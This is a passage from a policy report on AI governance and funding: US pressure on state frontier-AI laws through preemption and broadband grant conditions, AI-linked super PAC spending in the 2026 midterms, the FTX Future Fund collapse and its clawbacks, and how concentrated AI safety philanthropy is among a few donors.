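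Other WHO members replaced part of the money. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their compulsory fees by 20%, which brings in about $90 million a year, and China pledged $500 million over five years. Even if all of China's pledge is new money, the two add up to about $190 million a year, or 30% of what the United States had been paying. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and planned to shed nearly a quarter of its staff. Cuts to foreign aid by several European governments also contributed to the shortfall.

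The members still adopted a treaty on preparing for pandemics that same month, by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions and without the United States. They postponed one of the hardest questions, how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Argentina announced that it would also leave, but most members stayed.

If the United States left, the Network would probably suffer more from losing access to unreleased American models than from losing money, because its members pay for their own staff and computing power. The models are similar to the pathogen samples in that a country that has them can withhold something its partners cannot buy elsewhere. More money from Britain or Japan could pay for extra testers, but it could not replace the models.

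The rules for leaving the WHO also protected it less than they seemed to. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it required the United States to give a year's notice and pay its dues for the current year in full before withdrawing. Within a week of Trump's order to withdraw, the main American public health agency told its staff to stop working with the WHO, and the United States left a year later with about $260 million unpaid.

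## How federal pressure and campaign money affect state AI laws

Congress has never required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans or report accidents. Executive Order 14110 required some reports from them until President Trump revoked it. State legislatures have since written most of the binding American rules for advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argued in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

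A president can revoke an earlier president's order but not a state law. Congress can override a state law through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress may forbid states to regulate a subject, or a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company could not obey both. A federal law may set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than Congress does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. A president who wants to preempt state law has to rely on a statute, and Congress has passed none on the safety of advanced AI.

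### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three as oversight laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California and New York impose their heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden used the same computing threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the two states kept it in use after the federal government had dropped it.

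| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
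| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The similarity between New York's law and California's is partly deliberate. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. A company can satisfy both states by following whichever rule is stricter on each point. For example, it meets both states' reporting deadlines if it reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when lives are at risk.

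Neither state tests models or approves their release. Companies write their own safety plans, so a weak plan can be legal if the company publishes and follows it. Still, a testing institute in London or Singapore can read the plans without asking the US federal government for access. It can learn less from incident reports, which California keeps confidential.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

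In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, partly because budget bills may not contain provisions unrelated to spending. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The count exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban, since Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted for removal after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

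On 11 December 2025, Trump revived the link between broadband money and state AI laws in Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He complained of "50 discordant" state standards and gave several agencies instructions and deadlines. The order did not itself invalidate any state law (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

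| Instruction in the order | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | The attorney general created it on 9 January |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | 11 March | It missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department sets conditions for leftover broadband money | 11 March | A partial notice in September left most of the question open |
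| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | It proposed a statement for public comment on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | It had not begun by late March, because it was waiting for the list |
| White House advisers propose a preemption law | None | The White House published a framework on 20 March |

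Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* concluded in spring 2026 that the order had brought no clarity or consistency.

In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. The suit challenged a law that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado was dictating what the company's model could express and regulating conduct outside the state. The department argued instead that the law itself authorised discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

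No court ruled on either argument before Colorado changed the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement, based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have sped up Colorado's move to weaken the law, but they did not start it. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once. The FTC's July proposal still singled out the old Colorado law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

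Colorado's retreat is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those laws concern catastrophic accidents and misuse, so the equal protection argument would not obviously apply to them. The federal government would have to rely on less tested claims, such as that forced disclosure violates free speech or that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry. In late November, it was still an open question whether the Justice Department or the FTC would obtain a ruling before Congress acted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the order, says the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

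### How a grant condition works

Grant conditions let the federal government influence state laws that it has not preempted. A state can still pass such a law, but it loses grant money if it does.

The money at stake comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, for which Congress provided about $42 billion in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, approves each state's plan and releases the money. The Trump administration rewrote the programme in 2025 to favour cheaper technology, and about $21 billion remained after states had planned their construction projects, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). States had hoped to spend the remainder on needs such as devices and digital skills. Trump's order would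 deny these leftover "non-deployment" funds to states with onerous AI laws, but does not threaten construction money.

The order also directed other agencies to look for grants they could use in a similar way. A state that already had an AI law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The law would stay on the books, so an outsider might not notice that the state had stopped enforcing it.

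BEAD already has a condition of this kind. States must agree not to hold participating companies to rules on broadband prices or net neutrality, the principle that providers treat all internet traffic equally. According to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026), NTIA told providers in May 2026 to report state contracts that left out the required wording, and warned that those states could lose their awards. New York replied that providers must obey all its laws, including a price cap. Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026) reports that California accepted its money in November but said it still wanted to enforce net neutrality. A similar dispute over AI laws could continue long after a state had taken the money.

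Courts limit such conditions in three main ways. First, a condition must be clear and relate to the purpose of the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because the rule concerned safe travel. Second, the loss must not be so large that states have no real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that a condition was coercive because states that refused to expand public health insurance could lose over 10% of their budgets. Third, the executive branch needs authority from Congress to set a condition. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without that authority.

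Coercion would be hard to prove. Missouri, for example, stands to lose $900 million, but that is a one-time sum equal to less than 2% of its annual budget of roughly $50 billion. States' better argument is that Congress never tied broadband money to AI laws. House Democrats call the condition an unlawful impoundment, a refusal to spend money that Congress has approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The administration can reply that the 2021 law gives NTIA some discretion over how states use leftover funds. Trump's order applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and no court has yet decided what that extent is.

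No state had visibly lost money because of the condition by autumn 2026, because NTIA had not decided how the leftover funds could be used. On 3 September it offered some of them for another round of construction. A day later it said that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting when senators pressed the agency on 30 September (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay hurt states with no AI laws as much as it hurt California.

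### Bills that legislators dropped

The threat affected legislators before the government had carried it out. In Missouri, a Republican senator proposed a bill under which some person or company would always be liable for harm an AI model caused. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that colleagues objected during debate that the bill could cost the state its $900 million. NTIA had said it would target only a "handful" of state laws but had not named them, so the Missouri legislators could not rule out that theirs would be one.

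In Louisiana, representatives said they had dropped or stopped work on four AI bills after the governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills. This is good evidence of federal influence, because the legislators gave the reason themselves. It is weaker evidence that the broadband money influenced them, since a Republican legislator may not want to defy a Republican president even when no grant is involved.

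Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, was the closest case to the laws in California and New York. It would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House called it "unfixable" in a one-page memo that gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill later that year and plans to reintroduce it next session.

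All three states have Republican legislatures. In Connecticut, which Democrats run, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the technology industry asked him to veto it. Federal pressure therefore seems to have slowed state laws mainly among the president's allies, leaving the binding rules concentrated in Democratic states. That could make the rules look more partisan than they are, since a Utah Republican wanted much the same duties as California Democrats.

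### Who funded the AI political groups

Meanwhile, companies and investors tried to influence who would write the next laws, largely through super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

The political network Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one light federal standard instead of many state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million raised directly. The network has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without disclosing its donors, so the filings do not give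 a complete account of its funding.

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the arm of Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic would have to obey those rules itself, but it also competes with OpenAI, so its donations may not be purely altruistic.

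Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Supporters of regulation were therefore not outspent in this contest, though Andreessen and Horowitz also gave to other political causes.

| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York, House primary | $8 million against him, $15 million for him | Lost |
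| Scott Wiener, California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina, House primary | More than $1.6 million from a Public First committee | Won |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million or $4.8 million for her, depending on the report | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Montana, House | More than $500,000 from Leading the Future's Republican arm | Lost |
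| Byron Donalds, Florida, governor | More than $2 million from Leading the Future | Won, then backed state AI rules |

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act and Wiener wrote SB 53. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, also won a House seat with Public First's help.

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, write that both groups largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. An Intercept analysis of FEC records, reported by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of the two networks'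 direct spending went to contested general elections, while $50.7 million went to primaries.

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, through committees including its American Technology Excellence Project. State legislators write the laws that the industry objects to, so this money may affect those laws more than donations to congressional candidates would. It is also harder to track, because committees report spending on state races in separate state records, not FEC filings.

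### Whether the money changes votes or deters legislators

Campaign research suggests that the groups were right to concentrate on primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising changed almost no one's choice of candidate in general elections, where most voters already follow their party. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where candidates share a party and voters often know little about them. Leading the Future gave a similar reason for focusing on primaries, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

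Even so, the Bores race is weak evidence that campaign spending can defeat a supporter of regulation. His opponents spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent almost twice as much for him and he still lost. This one race doesn't show whether he would have won without any of this spending.

Money could affect laws without changing an election. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) describes an interest group that threatens to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group never has to pay, so its recorded spending understates its influence. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, has accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate legislators in this way.

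A threat like this works best against a legislator who acts alone. With $54 million, a group could pay for six campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores, which is enough to oppose a single sponsor of an unwelcome bill but only six of 30 sponsors. Legislators who fear the money have a reason to act together. Lau and colleagues report that in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. Its members did not give protection from super PACs as a reason.

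Studies of whether money changes policy disagree. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed earlier research and found that most studies showed no clear effect of contributions on how legislators voted. But votes are a poor test of deterrence, because deterrence also keeps bills from reaching a vote. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) looked at the laws themselves. It found that after the Supreme Court struck down state bans on corporate election spending in 2010, the states that had these bans adopted policies more favourable to business than states that had never had one.

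The AI groups' record is too short for a comparable study. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so a legislator might now fear voters more than donors. Donalds supported state rules after taking the industry's help, so he apparently did not feel bound by it. OpenAI employees also objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation.

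Leading the Future may not need a majority of legislators on its side to block a federal law, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Donors can help block a federal law much more easily than they can help pass one. But blocking one leaves the state laws in place, which is an awkward result for this group.

### One national rule or several state laws

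The technology industry's main argument for preemption is that companies need consistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cites online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages but limit the personal data it may keep to do so. He says such conflicts hurt small companies most and may lead them to leave some states. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would leave the federal government $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue that depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

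This argument is stronger for state AI bills in general than for the laws on the most powerful models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they place little burden on small firms. So far, the two laws duplicate each other more than they conflict. Compliance costs would rise if other states defined incidents differently or required separate audits, and a federal law could prevent that. A federal agency could also see classified intelligence and deal with foreign governments more easily than a state office can.

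The main argument for state laws is that they can survive a change of policy in Washington. If California, New York and Illinois each had a 10% chance of repealing their law in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1%. A federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, could override all three laws at once. A later administration that disliked the federal law could also enforce it weakly while states remained unable to replace it. With a federal floor, which sets only a minimum standard, stricter state laws would still apply.

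Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would use the same computing threshold as the laws in California and New York. The original text would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the existing state laws. An earlier draft limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

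After the midterms, Trahan proposed a federal minimum standard instead, which would override only weaker state laws. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would survive and California's 15-day rule would not. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might have a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident, and someone would have to decide which law protected people more. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She would still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

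## What happens when a field depends on a few donors

Wealthy donors fund many of the independent researchers, training courses and meetings in AI safety. When a field's money comes from a few sources, one person's bankruptcy or change of mind can hurt organisations in several countries at once. AI safety researchers learned this in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

### What the FTX Future Fund paid and promised

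FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. By September it had awarded $160 million.

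Seventy-six of the 262 awards were for AI, but they totaled only about $20 million. Sixty of the 76 came through "regrantors", people outside the fund's staff who each had $100,000 or more to give away. The fund usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. A researcher might have dealt only with a regrantor, even though the money came from Bankman-Fried's fortune.

Press totals for FTX's spending on AI are much higher because they include an investment. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this bought shares in Anthropic. The remaining $30 million or so matches the amount the Future Fund had set aside for AI safety. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which manages what is left of the company for its creditors, sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic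 kept the money it had raised. The estate asked grantees to return their grants because FTX had received nothing from them that it could sell.

The grantees included Cornell University, which received $1.5 million for AI safety research, and the Alignment Research Center, which received $1.25 million. The center's evaluation team later became METR, one of the outside evaluators that now work with OpenAI. Across all subjects, at least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of more than $100,000 each.

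FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the Future Fund, resigned and wrote that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised, but gave no total. Another Bankman-Fried foundation paused the remaining instalments of a grant to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

The grants the fund would have made in later years were probably a bigger loss than the unpaid promises. Its records suggest that it awarded about $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

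### How the estate asked for money back

American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some payments made before the bankruptcy, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, so that they do not benefit at other creditors' expense. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022), by Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, explains how this could affect grantees. A "preference claim" covers payments in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which for FTX means since about 11 August. A "fraudulent conveyance claim" can reach back two years and tends to concern large or irregular transfers. Gifts are especially exposed to such claims because the donor receives nothing of equal financial value in return.

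The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, so every grant it had paid fell within the two-year period. Grantees who had a binding promise but had not been paid could file claims as creditors, though there might be nothing left for them. One researcher could therefore be asking the estate for money while another with a similar grant received a demand to return it. FTX warned that it could still pursue grantees who gave the money to another charity, as well as anyone who received it afterwards.

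The same lawyer, writing as Molly in *FTX Examiner Report*, quotes the results that a court-appointed examiner published in 2024. The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations on a list of more than 1,200 to charity. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They thought the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth, but many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters demanding repayment. These grantees might need to pay a lawyer even if the estate never sued.

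Larger organisations had to deal with the estate for longer. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities that housed several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its *EV updates* announced that it had repaid $26,786,503, everything it received from FTX in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million.

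### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, replaced some of the lost funding. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy's first response was to pause most new grants for AI, pandemics and effective altruism. In its public statement, *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said the pause would probably last about a month. It continued to honour existing commitments and made some urgent grants. It said it would have to fund a smaller proportion of the projects it considered, because it expected more applicants and its own capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly due to a fall in Meta's share price.

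Open Philanthropy then invited applications from grantees who had lost Future Fund money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, but did not promise to replace their grants. For example, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for research on how neural networks handle new data. It also gave individual grantees a total of $753,162 to help them change careers. That sum excludes support for organisations, so the total support was larger.

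Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave more as well. His Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $21 million in the first half of 2023, compared with roughly $18 million in all of 2022. Several new grantmaking bodies opened in 2023, but together they committed less than $10 million. Tallinn was the main donor to one of them, Lightspeed Grants, which had about $5 million to give and received around 600 applications.

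### How the loss reached coordination

The Future Fund's collapse also affected organisations that had never received its money. Suppose a funder has $50 million and good applications for that amount. If another donor's failure brings in a further $30 million of equally good applications, the funder can support only 62.5% of the total, and a group with no connection to the failed donor may lose a grant it would otherwise have received.

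A shortage of staff also limited Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. As late as September 2023, only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. Some applicants may therefore have waited for a decision or never received one, even if there was money for them. Research groups that might have shared methods were also competing for the attention of the same few people, although there is no documented case of a joint project failing because of this.

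There is better evidence that FTX's collapse disrupted organisations that bring others together. Effective Ventures cited the events of 2022 when it decided to spin off its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences, and the careers service 80,000 Hours. It planned to make them independent over one to two years, and expected this to make them more resilient but create some friction. The Center for AI Safety gathered signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and five months later the FTX estate was trying to subpoena the center.

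Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* describes a demand by FTX's bankruptcy estate to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs a conference venue in Berkeley. The estate said FTX money had helped to buy the property. Protos also repeated a Guardian report that supporters of eugenics had spoken at conferences there, so its coverage of the donation dispute was also about the venue's guests.

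The number of cancelled posts is unknown. The career grants suggest that some people left their projects, and Tham and colleagues' study of interrupted medical grants suggests that junior researchers probably suffered most. But some Future Fund grantees had other jobs, and a growing AI industry could hire many of the rest.

Reputational damage in policy circles is even harder to separate from other causes. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest American political donors in 2022, and after his arrest many people associated effective altruism with fraud. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. Critics told Politico that a billionaire's network was directing lawmakers' attention toward remote dangers. Because Open Philanthropy had no part in FTX's fraud, the criticism suggests that donor concentration can itself make policy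 advice look suspect.

Governments nevertheless did more on AI safety in the year after the collapse. Britain set up its taskforce and held the Bletchley Park summit, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and public interest in AI rose sharply. Losing the Future Fund is very unlikely to have helped coordination, so a simple comparison of the years before and after would be misleading. The loss seems to have disrupted particular grantees and conveners but to have been too small to stop governments from acting.

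### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

A donor can also withdraw gradually. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear security by the end of 2023. Politico reported that MacArthur supplied 40% to 55% of the world's non-government funding for nuclear policy from 2014 to 2020. To replace all of that money, the remaining donors would have had to give 67% to 122% more.

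MacArthur still had money but chose to leave the field after outside evaluators doubted that its strategy could still reach its main goal. It made final grants of about $30 million and gave grantees more than two years' notice, which they could use to look for other donors or finish projects. Future Fund grantees had days, and many then had to keep money in reserve in case the estate demanded it back.

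Advance notice that a donor is leaving doesn't by itself bring in new donors. The Future Fund gave a grant to Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, partly for work on nuclear weapons policy. The grant could have replaced some of MacArthur's support, but the Future Fund collapsed within months. The effect of MacArthur's exit on the work itself is hard to measure because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 increased both the nuclear danger and interest in reducing it.

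The comparison suggests that advance notice can spare grantees an emergency, but a field that loses half its private money still has to shrink or find that money elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of losing a donor

A simple model shows why both the number of donors and the links between them matter. Suppose that donor i supplies a share sᵢ of a field's money and leaves in a given year with probability p. When a donor leaves, the field loses its whole share. The average loss is p, however many donors there are. If the donors leave independently, the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average, is

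√[p(1 − p)Σsᵢ²].

Squaring the shares gives large donors much more weight. With p = 0.1 and shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 19 percentage points. With ten donors who each give 10%, the sum falls to 0.1 and the standard deviation to about 9.5 points.

| Donors | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
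| Shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10%, leaving independently | 10% | 19 points | 10% |
| Ten equal donors, leaving independently | 10% | 9.5 points | 0.2% |
| Any number of donors who all leave together | 10% | 30 points | 10% |

More donors make small losses more common. The chance that at least one donor leaves in a year is 34% with four donors and 65% with ten. An organisation with ten donors will spend more time replacing them, but it is much less likely to lose most of its budget at once.

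The benefit shrinks if the same event can drive several donors away. Let ρ be the correlation between any two donors' exits, where 0 means that they leave independently and 1 means that they always leave together. The standard deviation becomes

√{p(1 − p)[Σsᵢ² + ρ(1 − Σsᵢ²)]}.

With ten equal donors, the standard deviation of the field's funding rises from 9.5 to 22 points as the correlation between their departures (ρ) rises from 0 to 0.5. Above a ρ of about 0.36, funding from ten equal donors is less predictable than funding from the four unequal donors who leave independently. Recruiting more donors from one industry may therefore reduce the risk much less than their number suggests.

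The model doesn't account for how much notice a donor gives, whether it cuts only part of its funding, or whether another donor can replace it. It treats FTX's collapse and MacArthur's withdrawal as the same kind of event. A donor's exit can also lead a remaining donor to tighten its standards when more people need its help, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed.

### Who funds AI safety now

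Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest private funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main funders. Its figures are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. The table uses the bulletin's estimates except for Coefficient's 2025 total. That total comes from Coefficient and is lower than the bulletin's $400 million.

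| Funder | 2025 | Share of 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 70% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 12% | $350 million | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 6% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 7% | $30 million | 2% |
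| Smaller funders | $29 million | 6% | $50 million | 3% |
| Total | $505 million | | $1.78 billion | |

Two of the smaller funders have no forecast for 2026, so that year's total may be slightly low. Longview's forecast is double what it gave in the first half of the year. By these estimates, Coefficient's share is falling because other funders are growing faster than it is. With p = 0.1 and independent exits, the standard deviation falls from about 21 points in 2025 to 18 in 2026.

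Organisations in the table can have several donors or share donors with other funders. Longview advises several donors, so counting it as one overstates concentration. Coefficient also directs money for donors other than Good Ventures, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). If the same proportion applied to AI safety in 2026, Moskovitz and Tuna would supply about 45% of the field's total. But some smaller funders depend on the same people. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, started with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

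Such fast growth is also risky. If Coefficient cut its giving back to the 2025 level and other funders gave the same amount as before, the field's funding would fall by 36%. Organisations that hired because of their 2026 grants would then be in much the same position as medical researchers after the NIH's budget boom. Coefficient expects philanthropic money to keep growing and thinks organisations need time to prepare for it, but says the amount and timing are unclear.

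New money can also take people away from government testing. Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at UK AISI. Resolution may produce research that every testing institute can use, but Britain has to maintain its own expertise while a much richer employer recruits from the same small group of experts.

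### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

The next large donors are likely to come from the companies whose models the field studies. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and its AI work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, the safety of models and effects on young people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Those pledges cover many causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. They also take time to become grants, because a donor usually has to find a buyer for shares in a private company.

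Many older donors have similar ties. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) also invested. Schmidt's foundation is among the smaller funders in the table. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, funders linked to these investors account for about 79% of the expected 2026 total.

Less than 79% of the money may depend on AI share prices, because some of these investors may have sold their stakes, and Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes elsewhere. In earlier years, Open Philanthropy's grants did not closely follow public estimates of Moskovitz's wealth, which suggests that a rich donor can keep giving through a bad market. Still, if a fall in AI shares led all these funders to cut their giving by 30%, the field would lose about 24% of its money. In the simple model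 of exits, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 increases the standard deviation for 2026 from 18 to 25 points.

Some donors see an advantage in owning AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares gain value just as safety research becomes more urgent, and if progress stalls, the field needs less money. But shares can fall for reasons other than slow progress. A price war between developers could reduce their profits while their models kept improving. Bad news about a developer's safety could also reduce the wealth of donors who own its shares when evaluators most needed to examine its models.

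Donors with a stake in a developer also have a conflict of interest when they fund people who evaluate it or argue for stricter laws. Grantees may avoid a subject without anyone telling them to. There is no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's founders have used their funding to suppress research, and the foundation's AI safety grants are too new to judge.

### What one large funder can do well

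A large funder with experienced staff can act much faster than a group of donors who each investigate an application. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This speed is useful when a new model urgently needs testing, but having fewer approvers also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

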